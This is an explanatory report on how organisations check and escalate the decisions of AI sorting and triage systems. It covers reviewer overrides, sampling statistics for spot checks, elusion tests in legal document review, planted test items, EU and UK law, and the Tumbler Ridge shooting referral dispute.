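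Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people did worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident because they trusted their own information too much, although they gave the AI about the right weight. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%, though this had only a modest effect on accuracy. If the same is true of inbox reviewers, telling them to trust the software more may not help. They may need to learn how often their own confident overrides are wrong.

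Automating whatever the AI does more accurately is dangerous for an inbox, because accuracy gives all mistakes the same weight. If 1,000 journal messages each have a 2% chance of being urgent, software that leaves them all unflagged is right 98% of the time. A case manager who finds 10 of the 20 urgent messages and wrongly flags 29 ordinary ones is right only 96.1% of the time, so under the rule, the software would decide instead. But the case manager's work is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. An inbox would certainly need an objective other than accuracy, which Agarwal and colleagues' method allows.

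Better models also leave people less to add. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using their existing data on how people respond. The best arrangement still gave people some statements, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. But fact-checking from Wikipedia suits language models unusually well. People would presumably have much more to add on the messages from Medicaid patients, where three leading models missed most of the hazards that physicians identified.

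### What happens to overrides afterwards

DWP retrains its model on the flags that staff apply, so an override affects future messages as well as the current one. This makes good overrides more valuable and bad ones more harmful.

Suppose 50 messages contain the misspelling "nowere to sleep", 40 of them are urgent, and the sorter flagged none. If case managers notice 40% of the urgent ones, they flag 16. If developers then treat every unflagged message as routine, only 32% of the training examples with this phrase will be labelled urgent, when the true figure is 80%. The new model will probably do better than the old one but still underestimate how often the phrase signals urgency. If case managers notice none of the 40, all 50 messages will be labelled routine, and retraining will make the model more confident in the wrong classification.

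Reviewers' false alarms also get into the data. In the earlier example, case managers added 1,624 correct flags and about 9,460 wrong ones, so a model trained on those flags unchecked would learn mostly from mistakes. Even expert labels are noisy. The clinicians, for example, often changed their minds about the same reading.

Overrides also cover only the items that somebody saw. When reviewers read only flagged items, they can remove flags but not add them, so their corrections only teach the model to flag less. Repeated retraining could steadily reduce false alarms while increasing misses, and the reviewers would see only the drop in false alarms.

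When the sorter's label influences a reviewer to agree with it, the new training data partly repeats the old model's output. Developers can reduce these problems by treating untouched items as unlabelled, having a second person confirm overrides before training on them, and adding a random sample of messages that people labelled without seeing the sorter's answer. The random sample takes the most staff time, but only it adds messages that nobody would otherwise have read.

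### The authority to override in law

Some organisations will have to let people override the AI. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer whose manager discourages every override arguably lacks that authority, even if the software allows overrides.

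Neither article sets a minimum error-catch rate or requires overrides to improve the results. An organisation could provide the button, the training and the written authority and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including classifying emergency calls, prioritising the dispatch of emergency services, and triaging emergency patients. It also lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A sorter that only puts benefit claimants' messages in order would probably fall outside these entries, since it doesn't decide eligibility or handle emergency calls. DWP's work in the UK is outside the Act anyway.

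The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but these usually come with a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision.

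This rule can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

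By the same reasoning, a sorter's label could count as the decision if staff nearly always follow it and the consequences for the person are serious enough. Automatically closing a request for emergency help might qualify, but moving a routine query down a list for an afternoon is unlikely to. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a related test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

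An organisation could better defend its process by showing what evidence reviewers looked at, the reasons they gave for overriding the AI, and how many known errors they caught. A high agreement rate would not be enough on its own.

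## What spot checks can and cannot find

To learn how many urgent messages its sorter misses, an organisation needs people to read some of the messages the sorter left unflagged. Reading a sample like this is called a spot check. Spot checks measure common errors well, but the worst errors in an inbox are rare, and finding them takes far more reading than most people expect.

### How many messages to read

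If a share e of items are wrong, the chance that n random items are all right is (1 − e)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n

In the journal example, one in 467 unflagged messages is a miss. A team leader who reads 50 of them at random has about a 10% chance of coming across a miss. For a 95% chance, she has to read about 1,400, which takes 23 hours at a minute each. If she notices only half of the misses she reads, she has to read about 2,800.

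The same formula shows that a clean sample proves little. If n random items contain no errors, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. After 50 clean messages, the error rate could still be nearly 6%. In the journal that would be about 110,000 misses a month, over five times the number of urgent messages assumed in the example. Even 1,400 clean messages would show only that there are at most about 4,050 misses, and that many misses would put the sorter's recall at roughly the level DWP already reports.

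Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no method of choosing the messages avoids this. To certify that N unflagged items include fewer than m misses, without assuming anything about where misses lie, an organisation has to check a number of items proportional to N/m, even if there are no misses. A plain random sample needs about 3N/m checks, so certifying fewer than 1,000 misses a month in the journal would take about 5,700 checks with no misses found.

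### Checking only what the sorter flagged

Flagged messages are the obvious ones to check because they are few and already in a list. Reading 1,000 of them would measure the journal's precision to within about two percentage points, but would reveal nothing about important messages the classifier failed to flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this with two inboxes that have identical flagged items. In one, none of the unflagged items matter, and in the other they all do. Checking the flagged items gives the same result in both, so it cannot distinguish between them.

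Daily checks of DWP's letter scanner may not have found the vulnerable writers it missed. According to DWP, staff manually reviewed the model's outputs each day after deployment and used the reviews to refine its thresholds, and precision improved. DWP does not say which outputs they read. If they read only the letters on the scanner's daily list, they could find false alarms but not misses, and raising a threshold to remove false alarms may have created more misses. They may also have checked the subject labels on the other letters and found some vulnerable writers there.

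Also checking a random sample of unlisted letters would close the gap with little extra work. Sixty a day makes 300 in a working week, and if all 300 were clean, the rule of three would put the miss rate at no more than 1%. That still allows up to 250 missed letters a day, but checks on the list alone cannot set any upper limit.

### Fifteen letters per theme

Before deployment, DWP tested the letter tools on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. It says it made sure the model passed every test. Passing all 15 documents for a theme rules out only error rates above about 18% for that theme, and passing both real letters rules out only rates above 78%.

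Even the 18% is generous, because DWP used these documents both to test the tool and to adjust its label wordings and confidence thresholds. A team that keeps adjusting a tool until every document passes will end with a perfect score even if the tool is bad. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the sorter to be final before anyone looks at the labels used to certify it. If it fails, the team can use those labels to improve it, but the next test needs new ones.

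Synthetic letters may also be easier than real ones. Claude caught far more hazards in scenarios written by physicians than in real messages from Medicaid patients, and letters written to illustrate "financial hardship" probably mention money early and clearly. The daily review after deployment was a better test in this respect because it used real mail.

Pooling the themes lowers the limit, but only for the average across them. Eight vulnerability themes with 15 clean documents each make 120, which would bring the limit down to about 2.5%. Suppose 1,000 letters come from vulnerable people, 40 of them about domestic abuse. If the scanner catches 90% of the others and 25% of those 40, its overall recall is 87%, and few managers would look further. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) reports a milder example from legal work. A language model reached 89% recall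 and 85% precision on relevance overall, but the results varied by type of document and were more mixed when the model had to sort documents by issue.

The remedy is a separate sample for each group that matters. For missed letters, the groups have to be defined by something visible beforehand, such as the benefit concerned or whether the letter is handwritten, because nobody knows an unlisted letter's true theme before reading it. Showing with 95% confidence that one group's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks that find no misses, so eight groups take about 2,400. Being 95% confident about all eight at once takes about 4,000, because each extra group adds another chance that a sample contains no misses even though the group's miss rate is above 1%.

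### Samples that go out of date

A sample shows only how one version of the sorter handled one period's mail. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend considering a new validation whenever the prompt changes, the provider updates the model or the documents change substantially. A change in the documents is the easiest to overlook because it can happen without anyone at the organisation doing anything. For example, a new benefit rule can bring in many letters of a kind that was absent when the team drew its sample.

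A monthly check is useful only for detecting large changes. Suppose DWP read 1,400 random unflagged messages every month, of which about three would normally be misses, and investigated whenever it found six or more. It would investigate needlessly in about 8% of months, and if the miss rate doubled, it would notice in only about 55% of months. DWP could spot other signs of change without reading any messages. In the running example, the journal sorter flags about 5% of messages. A sudden fall to 3% would justify drawing a fresh sample, although it wouldn't show whether recall had got worse.

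### Labels that came from key words

Unlike the letters, the journal sorter had plenty of test data. DWP set aside 20% of its development messages for testing, including about 10,700 urgent ones, enough to measure recall to within a percentage point. But the urgent labels came only from messages with certain key words, so an urgent message without those words could count as ordinary.

When an urgent message contains none of the key words, the test counts the sorter as correct if it leaves the message unflagged and records a false alarm if it flags it. Measured recall is therefore too high, and measured precision slightly too low. Suppose another 5,000 messages a month are urgent but contain none of the key words, and the sorter flags 10% of them. The true recall would be 66%, compared with the published 79.7%. Adding test messages with labels from the same source would reduce random error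 but would not correct this bias.

DWP reports precision and recall for 2024 but doesn't explain which labels it used to calculate them. The labels may have come from flags that case managers added to live messages. If so, the recall figure would be too high, because a miss would count only if somebody noticed it. If case managers noticed 40% of misses, a measured recall of 79.7% would mean a true recall of about 61%. The remedy either way is to draw messages at random, regardless of their wording or how staff handled them, and have someone label them from scratch.

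### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued about this problem for longer than most. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that the other side legitimately asks for, which lawyers call "responsive" documents. There may be millions to look through, so software has helped to sort them for over a decade. An elusion test draws a random sample from the documents that the process set aside and counts how many were responsive after all. The share is the elusion rate, and from it

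missed documents = elusion rate × size of the discard pile

recall = found / (found + missed)

Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggests 10,000 are responsive. The process selects 8,500 and discards the rest. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten that are responsive, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Applied to all 491,500 discarded documents, that rate implies about 3,290 missed documents, nearly a third of the responsive ones, so recall is 67%. People sometimes misread the elusion rate as meaning 99.3% recall. The journal's figures are as easy to misread, with an elusion rate of 0.21% and a recall of 79.7%.

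An estimate based on ten documents is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%, and even that is too narrow because it treats the 10,000 as exact. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that measuring recall to within five percentage points takes 385 responsive documents, not 385 documents in total, as many people believe. With 1% prevalence, as in the journal example, a random sample would need about 38,500 messages to include that many. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

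What an elusion test can find depends on which documents are in the discard pile. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute over a cooling fan worn round the neck, in which the parties agreed to an order requiring elusion testing. The discard pile included both the documents that no search term had found and those that people had read and judged unresponsive. A test that leaves out the second group measures only the software, so it cannot find documents that people wrongly judged unresponsive.

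### A review that passed with 100%

This assumption failed badly in a 2026 study by Redgrave, an American law firm. A team of 24 reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, using software that learned from each decision and moved the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. A language model, Relativity's aiR, labelled the same documents separately. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's standard check of the documents it had set aside gave a recall of 100%, meaning that the team had missed no relevant documents. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing any labels, and his judgements put the team's recall at 64%.

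The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Within the random sample of 1,000 | Team with learning software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 47 | 64 |
| Responsive documents missed | 26 | 9 |
| Selected, but unresponsive according to the expert | 73 | 160 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 64% (52% to 75%) | 88% (78% to 94%) |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |

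Cormack and Grossman's *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) gives figures that account for the 26 missed documents. The software showed the team 71 of the 73 responsive documents, and the reviewers rejected 24 of them. A sample of what the software had set aside could have found at most the other two. Cameron adds that each wrong rejection went back into the software as a training example, so the mistakes also helped train it on what to set aside.

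*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) had already criticized vendors and commentators for wanting to validate only the software while exempting keyword searches and human review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected, as well as the discard pile. For the journal, that means also sampling messages that case managers have already read and answered as routine. Misjudging an urgent message is worse than leaving it in the queue, because nobody is due to read a misjudged message again.

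It is disputed whether the language model beat the team. Keeling, a co-author of the study, emphasises in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's own blog, that the model found more with 18 hours of lawyers' time instead of 1,123. Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison is uneven, because the team's result counts only documents that both the software and the reviewers accepted, while the model's result counts everything the model accepted. Recall would be 64% for the team and 59.5% for the model if reviewers could veto documents in both workflows, and 97% and 88% if they could do so in neither.

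Cormack and Grossman are right that the original comparison was uneven, but the 97% is not much of an achievement. The learning software had queued 34,409 documents by then, 76% of the collection, and they accept that reviewing that many would usually cost too much. They also recommend methods they developed themselves. The 100% figure was still wrong by the expert's standard, whichever tool was better.

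Practice with language models is still unsettled. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no legal authority declaring them reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest testing a prompt on about 1,000 random documents before running it on the whole collection, and keeping the test documents from whoever writes the prompt. They usually recommend a second test on the whole collection at the end, because people change some of the model's labels along the way. An inbox team could run the first test before switching on a new sorter, but it would have to repeat the second regularly because new email keeps arriving.

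### Checkers who see the label, and checkers who are wrong

The Redgrave expert also changed some of his judgements. After his blind reading, he reviewed 151 documents that he had called unresponsive and the model had called responsive, this time with the model's reasons shown. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, another six to "borderline". Keeling counts the ten as documents that the model helped a human catch. Cameron replies that nobody can tell whether the expert was corrected or merely persuaded, since no second expert judged the changes.

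The expert's second look at those 151 documents also could not have lowered the model's recall or precision, whatever he decided. Counting his ten changes raises recall from 88% to 89% and precision from 29% to 33%. If he was right to change his mind, his blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

Ahmadia and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which checkers label the sample blind, then see the original labels and reconsider every disagreement. Someone logs each change, and the blind result stays available if the changes look suspicious.

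Blind checkers still disagree. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement as the number of documents both people select divided by the number at least one selects. In the Redgrave study, agreement between the expert and the team was 0.32. Earlier studies found 0.16 to 0.35 between different professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 when one expert labelled the same documents twice. Some of the team's 26 "misses" were probably documents that competent lawyers would disagree about.

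When misses are rare, even a careful checker's false alarms can make the estimate far too high. Suppose a checker notices 80% of the misses in the journal's unflagged messages but also calls 0.5% of the ordinary ones urgent. She will report about 0.67% of messages as misses, which scales up to 12,700 a month when the true number is 4,060. Three-quarters of her reports will be false alarms. This is easy to fix, because she reports only about nine messages in a sample of 1,400, and a second person can read those in ten minutes.

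The second reader removes false reports but can't catch the misses the first reader overlooked. To account for those, the organisation has to know what share of misses its checkers notice and divide the number of confirmed misses by that share. If they notice half, two confirmed misses give an estimated total of four.

### Reading more where mistakes are likely

In a plain random sample, nearly all the messages reviewers read are obviously routine. With stratified sampling, reviewers divide the messages into groups and read a random sample from each, reading more from some groups than others. They might read more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, or more from claimants whom a delay would harm most.

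Suppose 95,820 of the journal's unflagged messages scored close to the threshold and contain 2,400 of the misses, while the other 1.8 million contain 1,660. Reviewers who check 1,400 messages drawn at random from the whole set would find about three misses. If they instead drew 700 from each group, they would find about 18, nearly all near the threshold.

These counts need weighting before anyone can use them to estimate the total. Say the checkers find 18 misses near the threshold and one elsewhere. Treating the 1,400 messages as an ordinary sample would give 25,700 misses a month, six times too many. But each message they read near the threshold stands for 95,820 / 700, or about 137 messages, and each one elsewhere stands for 2,571. So the estimate is

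18 × 137 + 1 × 2,571 ≈ 5,000

Over many samples, such estimates would average 4,060, the true figure, as long as every message has some known chance of being selected. A group that nobody samples adds nothing to the estimate, however many misses it contains.

Any one estimate can be far off. If the checkers had found no misses in the large group, the estimate would have been about 2,500, and if they had found two, it would have been 7,600. Splitting the checks equally reduces the typical error (one standard error) only from about 2,340 misses to 2,140. The best split for counting misses, nearly the reverse of the intuitive one, puts about 300 checks near the threshold and 1,100 elsewhere, which reduces the typical error to about 1,860. Heavy sampling near the threshold is therefore good for finding misses, helping the people who wrote the messages and improving the sorter, but not for estimating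 how many misses there are. The claimant with "nowere to sleep tonight" scored under 2%, so if the threshold is well above that, her message is in the large group.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a label known to be wrong that somebody puts in the queue to see whether reviewers notice it. Planted errors are used to estimate the error-catch rate, which is how often people catch the sorter's mistakes, whereas spot checks estimate how often the sorter makes them. Anthropic's permission-prompt study used one planted error per tester, and airports have routinely run this kind of test for many years.

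Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into some of these images. The officer either reports it or lets it through, and then learns that it was a test. Officers therefore see threat images more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and the tests produce a hit rate for each officer. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose hit rate is too low to stop screening until they have retrained and passed a test.

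In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They had 51 officers rate 600 of the test images, with at least 12 ratings for each. The officers judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some showed something physically impossible, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, and others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images in which the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

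Riz à Porta and colleagues wanted plenty of images that officers had missed, so they made these 25% of the sample instead of the natural share of about 10%, and weighted the ratings afterwards to correct for this. With those shares, each missed image should count as 0.4 of an image and each detected one as 1.2.

Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so officers would probably find fewer than 88% of real weapons. If they caught 98% of the unrealistic images, for example, they caught only 83% of the rest. The study didn't test officers with real weapons, so the size of the difference is unknown. An officer may also learn to look for signs of a test instead of for weapons. The hit rate is more trustworthy for comparing officers, since those who do better on the test images also do better in a certification exam.

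A team could test its case managers by planting urgent messages among the unflagged ones. Messages written for the test are likely to be too obvious. Urgent messages that the classifier really missed work better, once somebody has changed the identifying details, but their source matters. A test built from misses that case managers noticed and flagged will overstate how well they perform, because those misses were noticeable enough to catch. Misses from a random spot check include ones that case managers would have overlooked.

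Reviewers can also recognise planted messages as tests. Some airports' systems use complete pre-made bag images that have been checked for realism, but these work only where the officer can't see the actual bag. A case manager can nearly always make the equivalent check, because the claimant's payments and earlier messages are one click away. A planted message therefore needs a convincing claimant account behind it. The software also has to reveal the test as soon as someone acts on the message, before they call in a team leader or ring an ambulance.

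Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted messages, and 20 leave a margin of about 22 points either way. If one in every 100 unflagged messages were planted, a case manager who read 100 a day would see about 20 a month, enough to measure a team's catch rate but hardly an individual's. Planted messages would also be nearly five times as common as real misses. People tend to find things more often when they are more common, so the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

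## Deciding what to escalate, to whom and how fast

A case manager passes the test if she notices a planted message about suicide, but if the message is real, she may lack the authority or training to deal with it. The claimant's safety then depends on whether the message reaches somebody who has both. Much of the argument after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 was about escalation, because OpenAI's software had detected the killer's ChatGPT account and its staff had reviewed it eight months earlier.

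### Who can start an escalation

The sorter can escalate an item because its score falls between two thresholds, because it touches a listed topic such as eviction, or because automatic handling keeps failing, as when a claimant writes a third time after two automatic replies. It processes every item, so it can bring forward messages that nobody would otherwise have read. It can also count messages, which helps it detect patterns that someone reading one message at a time can easily miss. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. But low confidence can't trigger an escalation when the sorter is confidently wrong, as it was when it scored "Nowere to sleep tonight" under 2%.

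Reviewers escalate when they are in doubt or when a decision is beyond their authority, and the two kinds of case need to go to different people. A case manager who can't tell what "I won't be here" means needs another opinion. If they understand the message but can't authorise an emergency payment, they need a decision from someone who can, and asking a colleague's opinion only delays it. Reviewers can also catch cases where the label is right but the usual response is wrong. For example, if DWP has correctly reduced a family's benefit and the family writes that they can't heat a flat with a newborn baby in it, "Payments" is an accurate label, so there is no sorting error to detect.

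A complaint from the person affected can expose a mistake that the sorter made with high confidence and the reviewer agreed with, because that person knows things that are not in the message, including whether anyone replied. But complaints usually come after some of the harm is done, and only from people who know that something went wrong and are well enough to say so.

Complaints also come mostly from people who were treated too strictly. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, so a novelist who loses an account over a murder scene can object. People in danger from a user whom OpenAI decided not to report can't appeal, because they don't know about the decision. An organisation that counts its mistakes by successful appeals will therefore miss most of the cases where it was too lenient.

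### The parts of a working path

An escalation needs a trigger that staff can apply when they are tired. "Any mention of suicide, even as a joke" is easier to follow and test than "serious concerns". Test results can still be disputed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that researchers at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, used new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert, though older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations eventually produced some. OpenAI replied, in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the tests are weak evidence about the trigger,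 but a parent who had just linked an account could still have believed that the alerts were working.

The item then needs a named recipient and a deputy, since in a shared mailbox three people can each assume that another has dealt with it. Handovers between organisations are harder still, because each one takes time and gives somebody another chance to drop the case. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes news reports about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

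The information sent to the recipient matters just as much. The Brazilian man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. In an inbox, the team leader needs the original message, the earlier ones and a sentence on why the case manager is worried, because a summary alone may leave out something important. Other recipients, such as parents, should get less, because deciding whether to check on a child takes less evidence than deciding whether to arrest someone. OpenAI's alerts give parents only the information they need to support their child's safety, without access to the conversations.

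The time limit should depend on the possible harm, not on how quickly the team usually works. If a claimant writes that she has nowhere to sleep tonight, an answer tomorrow is too late. If nobody answers within the limit, the message has to pass automatically to someone else. If a case manager refers the claimant's message at 4.40 on a Friday to a team leader who left at four, it will wait until Monday unless there is a fallback, such as sending it to a second team leader after 15 minutes and then to a duty manager. If each team leader answers in time nine times out of ten, at least one will answer 99% of the time, but only if their absences are unrelated, and on a Friday afternoon they aren't. DWP's rule that any member of staff can ring the emergency services when there is an immediate threat to life is a better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on a manager being there.

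Even a recipient who is always available can be sent more cases than she can read. Suppose a team leader has time to read 30 cases a day properly. Case managers send her 20, of which four need her, and she deals with all four. Her manager then tells staff to escalate anything they are unsure about. She now gets 100 cases a day, of which six need her. If she reads 30 in no particular order, she will on average reach fewer than two of those six, down from the four she handled before.

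Case managers escalate fewer weak cases when they get feedback. A case manager who is told "This was about moving house, and she mentioned it on Tuesday" learns where to look next time. One who is told "I rang her and she has a bed tonight" knows that writing up the case was worth ten minutes. Without feedback, case managers can't tell a useful escalation from a nuisance, and many will probably stop escalating. Managers may then see escalations fall and conclude that there are fewer problems.

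### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

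On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

Accounts of the internal debate come from unnamed sources and from people suing OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that a safety team recommended a referral, that leaders vetoed it, and that the company put its reputation first.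 They also name the executive they say made the final decision. OpenAI denies that he was involved, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. O'Leary's letter describes the review but does not mention any disagreement.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

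O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, the account met OpenAI's standard for reporting, but OpenAI had already closed it. She does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. After lowering a threshold, an organisation can re-read the cases that narrowly missed the old one, which are usually few. Here, that review might have mattered more than the new rule.

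In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The province sued OpenAI in September, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the attack (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

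By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that it had no duty to warn anyone because it is not a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI also says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It has asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, saying its release could affect the police investigation, so outsiders can't judge how specific the conversations were. On 17 December, the court is due to hear a request to open the records.

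### Was the referral rule wrong?

Nobody disputes that the detection worked. The account met the threshold for a ban but, in OpenAI's judgement, not the one for a referral. The dispute is about where the referral threshold should have been and who should have applied it.

The old rule has one weakness that is clear without reading the chats. It requires planning to be imminent, so it works only if somebody is still watching when that happens. OpenAI ended the conversation it was monitoring when it banned the account, and it did not detect the second account until after the attack. A case that was serious in June but not yet imminent could become imminent without any reviewer seeing it. An organisation that closes an account for such a reason should probably either refer the case at a lower threshold or set a date to look for the user again.

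The rule also relied on what OpenAI could see. According to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), another summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health matters and temporarily removed guns. Conversations that looked too vague to an OpenAI reviewer might have looked different to an officer who knew about the guns. This is a good argument for referring uncertain cases to people with more evidence. But the police already knew something of the risk, and another report might have changed nothing.

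A lower threshold for escalation also has drawbacks. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause people and their families. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports several experts' objections. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that monitoring tools could flag minority groups disproportionately. She adds that therapists, unlike AI companies, are trained to assess threats and are professionally accountable for doing so. People who fear being reported may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including some who would have been talked out of them.

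In an invented example, reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year, and five of those users will attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 800 accounts, including three of the five. (OpenAI's recent rate of just over 200 a quarter is also about 800 a year.) Under a looser rule, they refer 4,000, including four of the five. The extra 3,200 referrals include one more future attacker and 3,199 people who would have hurt nobody. If the police prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about, preventing one more takes about 12,800 extra referrals.

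That may still be worth it. The threshold formula for review applies here too, with the harm of a needless referral replacing the cost of a review. Eight deaths outweigh a great many awkward conversations with a police officer, but far fewer 54-day detentions. The answer therefore depends largely on what the police do with a weak report, which OpenAI doesn't control.

In this example even the lower bar misses one attacker a year, and anyone who judged it by that case alone would call it a failure. Judging referrals only by their successes would be a similar mistake. OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but Rijo found that it linked to two news reports as support and gave no figures for arrests, countries or earlier quarters. A fairer test would follow up every account that reached human review in a given period, whether or not OpenAI referred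 it. New reviewers could also apply the criteria to old cases that include the Tumbler Ridge account, without knowing which one it is. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is weaker evidence, because everyone who made that judgement knew about the shooting.

An escalation policy also needs to specify who decides. Gizmodo described OpenAI's policy in 2025 as allowing a human reviewer who finds an imminent threat to report it to law enforcement. If the lawsuits are right, reviewers could only recommend a report. Having a senior person decide can keep decisions consistent across cases and protect users from one anxious employee. But senior managers also answer for the company's reputation and legal costs, and they may not have read the conversations. A compromise would let them overrule a recommendation only after reading the original conversation, recording a reason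 and setting a date to review the case again.

The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, argues that companies should settle in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter afterwards. He also points out that companies have an incentive not to look for dangerous conversations, because a company that looks may bear more responsibility than one that never did. It also risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats when Altman apologised, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed, but did not require, the company to share data with authorities to protect the public.

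### Fixed rules and scored rules

"Credible and imminent" requires a judgement about each case. A fixed rule removes most of that judgement by sending every message of a certain kind to a person, whatever its score. DWP already has such a rule for staff, who must discuss any written declaration of suicidal intent with the team leader.

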